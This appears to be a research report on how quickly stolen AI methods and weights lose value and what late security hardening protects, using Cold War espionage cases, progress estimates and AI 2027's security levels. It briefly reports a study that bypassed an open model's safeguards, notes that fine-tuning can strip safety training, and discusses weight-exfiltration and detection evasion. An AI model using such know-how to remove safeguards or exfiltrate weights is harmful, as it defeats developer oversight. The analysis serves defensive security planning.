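A rival has absorbed stolen knowledge when it has built that knowledge into its own work and no longer needs the copy. Kurchatov had to make this happen in secret, because he could not tell most of his colleagues that the Soviet Union had spies in the American project. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on Holloway's book, recounts that he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars. The physicists, who admired his intuition, then investigated them independently. By the time they finished, they had their own measurements and calculations and understood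 why the design worked.

In 1951 Soviet designers tested a bomb that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki type and was twice as powerful, according to Weapons and Warfare. Arresting Fuchs the year before had not affected that work, and recovering every page he had sent would not have either, because the designers needed nothing further from Los Alamos. RSA, by contrast, could make its stolen SecurID seeds useless because the thieves always needed a customer's server to accept them.

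East Germany absorbed much less in microchips. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 several informants partly met the request by delivering manufacturing information and a chip. The company had become good at using what the Stasi supplied, and had a Stasi office on its premises, but it still had to ask for the next generation of chips.

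### The conditions under which theft pays

Stolen technology helped most where the thieves nearly had it already. Glitz and Meyersson divided their cases into quarters by how far East German productivity lagged behind West German productivity. In the quarter with the smallest gap, each report had about twelve times the effect it had in the quarter with the largest, where they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Engineers in the more advanced industries could presumably make better use of the reports. Soviet physicists were in a similar position. In 1941, before any intelligence reached them, Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium.

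Skilled people also need the means to build what they understand. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money and a place to test among the things a bomb programme requires. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's account of gaseous diffusion years before it could make the process work. For AI, the missing input may be computing power. Denying a rival such inputs can slow it down even after it has the secret, though General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried this with uranium and failed. He claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium supply, but the Soviet Union later found all it needed.

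Whether a thief has to keep stealing depends on how fast the technology changes. A bomb based on a 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949, so one good set of plans was enough. Chips improved so quickly that a factory working from stolen documents needed a steady supply of new ones. Kao and Tadepalli found a related pattern among victims, whose revenue fell most in industries that spend relatively little on research, where an established technology can stay valuable for years. Better security can cut off the supply of new secrets, so it hurts a thief most in fast-moving fields and least where the rival has already learned to do the work itself.

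## How fast do stolen AI secrets lose their value?

AI methods change faster than atomic bombs or memory chips did, so a stolen method should be useful for less time. A thief who copies an unpublished training method gets it earlier than they otherwise would have, probably by months for most methods and by years for a few. Stolen weights also lose their commercial value quickly, but they can stay dangerous for much longer.

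### Four ways a thief's advantage ends

Suppose a rival company copies a training method in January that it would otherwise have learned in October. The theft saves it nine months. The sooner it would have learned the method anyway, the less the theft is worth.

The developer may publish the method, which ends the thief's advantage in a day. DeepSeek published a paper on R1's training method two days after releasing the model on 20 January 2025. Anyone who stole the method at the start of that month would have been about three weeks ahead of everyone else. OpenAI, by contrast, left the training method out of its GPT-4 report, so outsiders had to find it some other way.

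Other researchers may discover the same method independently. Nobody records how long this takes for individual methods, but companies behind the leaders usually match a leading model within two to ten months, depending on the test.

Employees may also take the method to a new employer. Non-compete agreements could slow this, but California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, does not enforce most of them. There is no published count of how often secrets spread this way, but a rough calculation shows that they spread faster when more people know them. Suppose each person who knows the method has a 5 per cent chance per year of joining a rival and passing it on. If 40 people know it, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them has done so after about four months. If only five people know it, reaching that chance takes about two years and eight months.

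Finally, a better method may replace the stolen one. Here the thief's advantage shrinks gradually, and researchers have measured the pace.

### How quickly better methods arrive

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results to estimate that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. At the eight-month pace, a thief who stole a complete set of the best methods and never updated it would need twice as much computing as an up-to-date competitor after eight months, and eight times as much after two years. Most thieves would do better, because they could add newly published improvements to the stolen methods.

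The eight-month figure is now out of date. It covers only a model's initial training, and only up to 2023, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after that stage.

It is also an average over very uneven progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Most of the rest came from a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data. These percentages are shares of the logarithm of the gain, so if methods had become a thousand times more efficient, the transformer would account for a factor of about 145 and everything else for a factor of seven. If Google had kept the transformer secret, a thief with a copy could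 have used it for years, but most smaller tricks would have been worth far less.

More recent estimates measure the cost of using a model rather than the computing needed to train it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average, and faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold) than on games (7- to 10-fold). It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score.

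An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was lower, very roughly five- to tenfold a year. One of its examples comes from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get roughly 27 per cent of the answers right. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, however, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months.

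| Measure | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed for training, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Cost of a given performance (Epoch AI) | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Cost of a given score, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| The same, when a score is new | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| The same, two years later | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

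The cost figures probably overstate how quickly methods go out of date. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also push prices down, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price drops ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

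### How far followers trail the leaders

The time followers take to match a leading model is the best available guide to how long a secret gives its holder an edge, because it reflects the combined effect of publication, rediscovery and job changes. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In a later Epoch AI comparison, open-weight models, which anybody can download and many of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026.

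*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag between those two ranges for hacking, where mistakes are harder to hide. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

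Other comparisons suggest that the lead has almost gone. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts the best open model of mid-2026 only 3.4 months behind. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March, and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". But small differences in scores can represent months of work. On Epoch's index, the four-month gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about 5 per cent of the leading score.

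These figures suggest that an ordinary training method has a half-life of roughly six months, counted from the release of the first model that uses it. A thief who copied the method before the release would benefit for longer.

### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 appeared 130 days later. It scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for the full version of o1, which Epoch dates to 17 December. DeepSeek had been much further behind in December 2024, when it released V3, which only matched a closed model that was almost ten months old.

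Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. OpenAI disclosed this general approach but not the details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Competitors still learned from the disclosure that the approach worked and was worth spending computing power on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and copy, unlike a subtle training trick that leaves no visible sign.

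DeepSeek published its own method about four months after OpenAI's release, so a thief who stole OpenAI's method on release day would have been about four months ahead of the public, and one who stole it a year earlier would have been about 16 months ahead. Most of the secret's value therefore lay in the period before OpenAI's competitors knew that such a model was possible.

The method remained essential after it stopped being secret. Epoch found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. A company that ignored the method would have fallen about 8 points further behind each year, as much as the whole gap between open and closed models in early 2026. A thief that used the method early would also have kept the models and experience it gained, even after everyone else caught up.

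It is unclear whether R1 is an example of independent rediscovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models, and American agencies date Chinese companies' alleged collection of outputs to late 2024 or earlier. If those outputs helped with R1, DeepSeek would have needed more than 130 days without them. DeepSeek may also have started work on reasoning before OpenAI's release, in which case the 130 days do not cover all the time it needed.

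### Stolen weights keep their abilities

The commercial value of stolen weights falls quickly. Roodman and Bye describe an OpenAI reasoning model, released in January 2025, that correctly answered 75 per cent of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI sold a model that did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. A company selling access to a stolen copy of the older model would probably have paid more to run it than OpenAI charged for the newer one.

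A stolen model keeps any ability to write malicious software or help with a weapon, and the developer can't monitor its use. It also keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo much of that with a little more training.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows what people can do with a capable model that its developer cannot control. It was not stolen, but Z.ai has no more control over downloaded copies than it would over stolen ones. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

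In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox web browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive them. The model used these fixes to find the flaws, then built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim would only have had to load a web page for the attacker to read their files and steal saved passwords. Barry had found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a model that far behind can still do serious harm.

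The additional danger from a particular theft can still fade. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Somebody who had stolen Mythos in April could have attacked those flaws while the defenders were still finding them. By September, a thief would have gained less, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, and anyone could download it. It had comparable abilities and weak safeguards.

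Software makers can also fix many of the flaws that an old model can exploit. Defending against biological weapons is much harder, because new vaccines and drugs take far longer to develop than software updates. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. If somebody stole one of those models, the theft could add to the danger until an equally dangerous model became freely available or better defences existed, which might take many years.

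Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. The thief may therefore gain some of the company's algorithmic secrets and can use them to train later models.

### What slows the decay

Methods stay secret longest when few people know them and nobody can detect them from outside. A subtle improvement in training might stay exclusive for years, but once customers can see a new feature, every competitor knows what to look for. The largest advances are rare, so something better is less likely to replace a stolen one soon.

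Training data is another exception. When experts write problems and marking instructions by hand, a competitor without them has to pay other experts to do the same work, and their wages do not fall 13-fold a year. The data does lose value as models improve, because problems that were once hard become too easy to teach them much. Rivals may also be able to buy it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

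Records of failed experiments, which the intruder in OpenAI's forum may have found, could also stay valuable for a long time, because the experiments are expensive to repeat. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The company could use that hardware for many projects, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a final run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model.

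A record of failures can mislead a thief, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that new methods improved small models much less than large ones. An idea that failed in a small experiment in 2023 might work in a much larger model now, and a company that trusted the stolen record would not try it.

### Computing power as a limit

An algorithmic secret lets developers do more with the computing power they have, so it is worth most to those who already have a lot. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These shares are based on where the chips are, and Chinese companies can rent some capacity abroad. But if Chinese developers stole a method that halved the computing they needed, and American developers were already using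 it, the Americans would still have about seven times as much computing power.

To make up for a sevenfold disadvantage in computing power through better methods alone, Chinese developers would need a lead over the Americans of nearly two years' progress at the 2012–2023 pace. They may not be able to buy enough computing power to close the gap soon. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve its AI systems substantially by 2030, but export controls limit its most important ways of doing so.

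The limit matters less to a company that only wants to catch up. Epoch estimates that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K2.5 model with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in computing. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, six months of better methods would cut the computing needed by less than half. Distillation, better techniques after the initial training, or preparation for the tests may explain the rest of the gap.

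Stolen weights require far less computing, because the thief does not have to train anything. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, which is within reach of a criminal group. A company selling a stolen model to millions of customers would still need a large data centre, so a chip shortage restricts commercial use more than it restricts hacking or espionage. It also does not restrict small users for long, because the best open models that run on a home graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI.

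### Theft and rediscovery look the same from outside

The lag between leading and following models already reflects any theft that took place. Suppose Chinese companies would need 12 months to catch up by themselves, but theft and distillation cut this to seven. Outsiders would see the same seven-month lag if the companies needed only seven months without either. Stopping both would add five months to the American lead in the first case and nothing in the second.

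The House Homeland Security Committee's view is closer to the first case. It concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The published counts of accounts and tokens are not enough to show whether it is right. But Chinese developers clearly do much of the work themselves, since they publish original methods that companies elsewhere can use, as DeepSeek did with R1.

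A change in the lag after a crackdown might help to separate the two, but several things are changing at once. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and names export controls and a crackdown on distillation as pressures. If the gap widened, it would be hard to say how much each had contributed.

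The published lags also start too late to measure the full value of a theft. They run from one model's release to another's, but companies work on methods and models for months before releasing them. If a thief copied a method six months before its release, and rivals needed another seven months to match the resulting model, the thief could have been ahead of those rivals for up to 13 months. But the lags could also overstate a theft's value, because followers may keep their best models private too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it was "quite possible" Chinese developers had very good unreleased models.

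## How should past theft change estimates of what late hardening protects?

A developer that hardens its systems after a theft cannot undo the theft, but it keeps producing new secrets while the stolen ones lose value. How much the hardening protects depends on how quickly the new secrets become worth more than the old ones. The following illustrative model uses assumed inputs, because nobody has measured what any AI developer's secrets are worth or how fast it produces them.

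### A model of the stolen share

Suppose the value of the secrets a developer produces each year grows at a rate *g*, and each secret loses value at a rate *d*. Suppose also that a thief copied everything the developer knew before the day of hardening and nothing it learned afterward.

If both rates have been steady for a long time, the total value of the developer's secrets also grows at the rate *g*. After *h* years it is *e*^(*gh*) times its value on the day of the hardening, where *e* is about 2.718. The stolen part gets no additions and only loses value, so it has shrunk to *e*^(−*dh*) of what it was. Dividing the stolen part by the total gives

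stolen share = *e*^(−(*g* + *d*) × *h*).

The stolen share therefore falls just as fast whether the developer invents more or its old methods go out of date sooner. If output doubles every year and secrets lose half their value every year, each rate is about 0.69 a year (the natural logarithm of 2), and the stolen share halves every six months.

| Assumed inputs | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
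|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles yearly, value halves yearly | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Output doubles yearly, value halves every 6 months | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| No growth in output, value halves every 3 years | 89% | 79% | 63% |

The middle row uses a half-life of roughly six months, which the gap between leading and following models suggests for an ordinary training method. The bottom row fits a developer whose most valuable secrets are a few subtle techniques that rivals would struggle to discover independently.

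The stolen share can fall faster than the value of what the thief holds. In the top row, the share is 25 per cent after a year, but the stolen secrets still have half their original value. The rest of the fall comes from the developer's new work, which makes the old secrets a smaller part of the total.

Delay matters most in a fast-moving field. With the top row's inputs, if a developer hardened today, a thief would hold 6 per cent of its secrets two years from now. If the developer waited a year, the thief would hold 25 per cent on the same date. With the bottom row's inputs, the same delay would raise that share only from 63 to 79 per cent.

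### Partial theft and leaks that continue

Thieves rarely get everything, and hardening rarely stops every leak. Let *p* be the share of the old secrets, by value, that the thief copied, and *q* the share of the new ones that the thief still gets through a foothold. Writing *s* for the stolen share in the simple model, the new share is

*p* × *s* + *q* × (1 − *s*).

If the thief in the top row copied 60 per cent of the old secrets and still gets 20 per cent of the new ones, the stolen share is 30 per cent after one year and 22.5 per cent after two, and it settles at 20 per cent. Without that foothold, it would be 15 per cent after one year and about 4 per cent after two. By the second year the foothold accounts for five-sixths of the loss, so finding it matters more than learning exactly what the thief first took.

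An attacker's foothold can also be an insider. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts insiders among the most significant risks to weights and trade secrets, and mentions recruitment of staff and deceptive applications for remote jobs. Replacing every password doesn't stop an employee from passing on what colleagues discuss. Hardening also can't fully prevent leaks through distillation.

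By the same formula, hardening protects (*p* − *q*) × (1 − *s*) of the developer's secrets if the thief would otherwise have kept taking the same share *p*. With the top row's inputs and no foothold, that is 75 per cent after a year if the thief had been taking everything, but only 15 per cent if the thief had been taking a fifth. Evidence of heavy past theft should therefore lower a developer's estimate of what it still has to itself today and raise its estimate of what hardening will protect. The higher estimate of protection applies only if the thief would have kept coming back, as an intelligence service probably would. A criminal who got in once by luck might never have returned.

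### When secrets depend on one another

The model adds up the values of separate secrets, but many secrets are useful only in combination. Suppose a method has ten steps and fails if any one is missing. A thief who has nine of them still can't use the method, so the developer keeps its lead until the thief discovers the tenth.

Physicists protected a missing step of this kind at the start of the Second World War. The reactors they were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, to sustain a chain reaction. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements in the United States suggested that graphite would work, and Leo Szilard persuaded him, against his first inclination, not to publish them. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, mismeasured graphite and concluded that it would absorb too many neutrons. The German project had no American figure to check this against, so it relied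 on heavy water. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, concludes that the mistake doomed the German effort. That is probably too strong, because the German project also had far fewer people and much less money than the American one. Still, the Americans gained something from secrecy even though Germans had already discovered fission, the most important idea.

Protecting the latest step achieves much less when an older one can replace it than when a thief needs both. If two techniques each halve the computing needed for training but cannot work together, a thief who has one gains nothing from the other. Most training improvements probably fall between these extremes, because their effects multiply. Ten improvements that each make training 1.3 times as efficient together make it about 13.8 times as efficient. A thief with nine of them gets a factor of 10.6 and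 can make up the difference by using 30 per cent more computing power.

Protection also achieves little once a rival has absorbed the early steps, as Soviet bomb designers had by 1951. Such a rival can discover many of the next steps itself, so each new secret stays exclusive for less time. This raises *d* in the model, which makes the stolen share fall faster even though the developer's lead is shrinking. The formula is therefore least reliable for the most capable rivals.

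Several companies may also hold the same secret. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the top American companies were no more than about two months apart, so they have probably found many of the same methods. Suppose three of them use one unpublished technique, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance that it is stolen from at least one of them is 66 per cent. If one of the three became perfectly secure, the chance would fall only to 51 per cent. A company that hardens alone can therefore protect its weights, which no other company has, but perhaps few of its methods.

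### New weights after an old leak

Nobody can steal a future model's weights before the developer trains it. A developer that finishes hardening before a training run can therefore protect the resulting weights, even if a rival already has the whole training recipe.

The value of protecting a model's weights after its training recipe has been stolen depends on the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the means to apply it. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A criminal group with a stolen recipe could not pay for the training, so protecting the weights denies it nearly everything. A large rival company could train its own version, so protecting the weights delays it and adds to its expenses but does not prevent it from gaining the ability.

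Late hardening can also help while a theft is under way. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, so a developer that stops the copying halfway may lose little. Stopping the theft of documents halfway may help less, because half of a folder of research notes may hold the one idea that matters. Slowing the copying gives the developer more time to notice it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a defence meant to make covert copying take days or even years instead of minutes or hours. It aims to help a developer move from SL3 (protection against criminal syndicates and insiders) to SL4 (protection against ordinary state operations).

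Hardening protects new weights only if it covers every place that will hold them. Aschenbrenner worries that the servers that run a model for users will be more numerous and less well protected than those that train it. A foothold left in either set of servers would give a thief the new weights, however strict the other defences were.

He also describes a case in which protecting later secrets would come too late. If a state stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, it could use the copy to make its own discoveries and would not need the developer's next recipe or next AI system. The value of the stolen copy could then grow after the theft, which the model rules out by assumption.

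### When nobody has found signs of a theft

A developer often does not know whether anyone has stolen its secrets. Finding no sign of a theft should lower its estimate of the chance that one happened, but by how much depends on how likely it was to notice one.

If thieves have robbed 50 of 100 companies, and each robbed company has a 30 per cent chance of noticing, then on average 15 find out and 35 do not. Together with the 50 that were never robbed, that leaves 85 companies with no sign of a theft, and 35 of them, or 41 per cent, have lost their secrets anyway. By Bayes' rule, a company that started with a 50 per cent estimate that it had been robbed should lower it only to 41 per cent after seeing no sign of a theft.

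| Estimate before the search | 30% chance of noticing | 60% chance of noticing | 90% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

The chance of noticing a theft by a state is probably low. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous uses of AI, said in a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most attacks by states are never detected. He based this claim on leaked records of the National Security Agency's targets, most of which never appeared in public reports. Some victims may have found the intruders and kept quiet, which weakens this evidence, but his claim fits the long-undetected intrusion at F5.

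According to the indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, Linwei Ding stole material from Google by pasting it from source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught him only because he then behaved carelessly, for instance by quickly starting prominent companies in China. If so, the known thefts come disproportionately from careless thieves, and we can learn little from them about careful ones.

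The estimated probability of a past theft should fall as time passes without evidence of one. If a robbed company has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the theft each year, a 50 per cent estimate falls to about 26 per cent after three years without a discovery. This assumes that the company keeps searching and still has its old logs. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days learns almost nothing new about an intrusion from two years ago.

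Outsiders learn less than the company does, because they hear of a theft only if the victim notices and discloses it. If victims notice 30 per cent of thefts and keep half of those private, the public hears about 15 per cent. Hearing of none then lowers a 50 per cent estimate that a theft occurred to 46 per cent. The lack of any publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights should therefore reassure outsiders only slightly.

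The same reasoning applies to forecasts of confirmation. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting site, asked whether anybody would confirm before 2027 that the "swarm" involved in a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had taken OpenAI's weights. Fourteen forecasters put the chance at 7 per cent. If only three in ten such thefts were confirmed in time, a 7 per cent chance of confirmation would imply about a 23 per cent chance of theft. But the forecasters may have thought that a real theft would almost certainly be confirmed in time, in which case the two figures would be nearly the same.

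A developer can multiply this probability by the stolen share to get its expected loss. Suppose it thinks there is a 41 per cent chance that a thief took everything before it hardened its security and that, if so, the thief would hold 25 per cent of its secrets a year later. Its expected loss is then about 10 per cent. But it should not plan as if it had lost 10 per cent, because it has lost either a quarter of its secrets or none.

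### Aschenbrenner's forecast of June 2024

In the best-known prediction about late hardening, Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness*, after leaving OpenAI, that American companies would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within one to two years, and that the failure would then be irreversible. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The two years ended in June 2026.

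He argued that companies had to protect their secrets years before they protected their weights. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not help China much, but the companies were already developing the methods AGI would depend on. The most important were reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data, which he expected to replace training ever larger models on internet text. He estimated that such secrets could be worth as much as ten to a hundred times more computing power, while American export controls on chips raised Chinese costs perhaps threefold.

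Those figures depend on how long the secrets stay exclusive. Ho and colleagues measured a 2.8-fold yearly improvement up to 2023. At that rate, ten times the computing power corresponds to about two and a quarter years of better methods, and a hundred times to about four and a half. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, which at the same rate corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. Aschenbrenner's estimate also included gains he expected from other improvements, but the advantage he described would have required the secrets to stay exclusive for far longer than recent ones seem to have.

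His main example, reinforcement learning, did reach China. DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model about seven months after the forecast. Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese government or a Chinese company stole the method, and DeepSeek may have worked it out for itself.

Collecting model outputs is the best-documented route. According to the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek collected answers from American models to train R1. The advisory's details are less reliable than its general charge. It dates the collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Most of the listed models also came out after the original R1, so they can only have helped later versions. Even if the general charge is right, the measures Aschenbrenner wanted, such as vetting researchers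 and isolating data centres, would not have stopped customers from collecting answers.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks Aschenbrenner's prediction of a durable American lead as wrong, because the best open models were only about three to six months behind. It adds that if a nearly equal model is available for download months later, locking down a laboratory "buys time, not denial". This fairly describes what hardening can achieve for most methods. But the verdict on Aschenbrenner is too quick, because he predicted a lead of years only if American companies defended their secrets, and he expected them to fail. He would have predicted a small gap after leaks, but a small gap would also be expected if Chinese researchers were simply good at rediscovering methods. The scorecard would reconsider its verdict if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of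 models in a row.

The House Homeland Security Committee came closer to Aschenbrenner's view in November 2026. Citing the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, it wrote that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The committee's assessment supports his claim that China would stay competitive, but again does not show how.

The word "irreversible" is the weakest part of the forecast. Any leak is irreversible because the thief keeps the copy, but with the top row's inputs, the stolen secrets would make up only 6 per cent of the developer's stock after two years of good security. Aschenbrenner's claim holds if the breakthroughs were more like the transformer, which stayed essential for years, than like an ordinary training trick. Reasoning methods are probably closer to the transformer, but they stayed secret for only months, and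 hardening cannot protect a method that competitors have already published.

He thought it was possible to defend secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people need the key details of any given breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them. He also noted that trading firms keep strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes, was more pessimistic and assumed that China already received nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. In the model, that is *p* = 1. Andreessen himself called this an assumption, and nobody has published evidence of theft that complete. If it were true, the case for hardening would be stronger, because there would be more future theft to prevent.

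### Separate security levels in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the scenario's assumptions about theft and turns RAND's five security levels into two separate scales.

Dean's weights security levels describe whether a company can, with 95 per cent probability, stop a given class of attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. The secrets security levels concern the most important 10 kilobytes of new technical information from the past month. To meet a level, a company must stop the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of it, which is about 170 words of plain text.

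Secrets are harder to protect than weights because a thief needs to move much less data. Stealing weights would require moving about 2 terabytes a month, while stealing secrets would require moving one kilobyte. Dean described the difference as around a million times, but by his figures it is two billion.

Both scales measure new theft over a fixed period, so they correspond to *q* in the model and leave out *p*. A company could reach the highest level on both even if a rival still had everything it copied in earlier years.

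Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the second security level for weights at the end of 2024 and expected the leading companies to reach the third in 2026. In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. The company then raises its protection of weights to the fourth level and, with government help, reaches the fifth around the end of the year. Its protection of secrets doesn't reach the fifth level until 2028. Dean expected that through 2026 a thief with $1 million could still get secrets, and that perhaps even a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner would work.

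Insiders are the main reason for the lag. Dean assumed that about 0.5 per cent of employees with access to the most valuable secrets were leaking them to the other side, a rate he took from the Manhattan Project. He assumed this would rise to 1 per cent in 2026, or about 20 spies or coerced people among around 2,000 such employees. In the scenario, OpenBrain cuts the number with access to 200 and then to 100, and the last spy happens to lose access in the second cut. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one spy is 87 per cent among 200 people and 63 per cent among 100. A real company would need to be lucky or very good at choosing whom to remove to do the same.

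The scenario sets the theft in 2027, so events have tested little of this so far. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, found in February 2026 that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, but it did not grade the security levels. If the theft were delayed in proportion, it would happen in early 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support for Dean's expectation about weights. It notes that some developers had committed to protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is the third level. Others had made no public commitment, and a commitment does not prove that a company has reached the level.

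*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions from the scenario as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track by April 2026. It noted that Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws by itself about a year before the scenario's comparable model. If attackers gain such abilities early and defenders do not use them first, a company's security could fall on Dean's scale even if its own practices stay the same.

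FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had worked on the scenario's timelines, noted that China's predicted part in events was absent "or just now known" (probably a slip for "not known"). The forecaster treated this as evidence against a major Chinese role. It is some evidence, but a successful secret theft would have looked the same in April 2026. Five months later, American agencies published their account of Chinese distillation.

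### How often would a rival steal the weights?

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals OpenBrain's weights only once. Critics called this naive, because a state with spies inside the company and knowledge of its systems would probably try again, and could also distil the models from their outputs. The AI 2027 team replied that whether to include a second theft had been a toss-up. They settled on one theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a repeat much harder, and because China was by then only two or three months behind, so another theft would gain it little.

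The company's quick fix is to close most of the fast connections out of its data centres, so that another copy would take more than three months. This works less well if models get smaller or thieves compress them. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut a three-month copy to about three weeks. One commentator who read the scenario before publication thought China would probably steal the results of later training again, and perhaps the full weights too.

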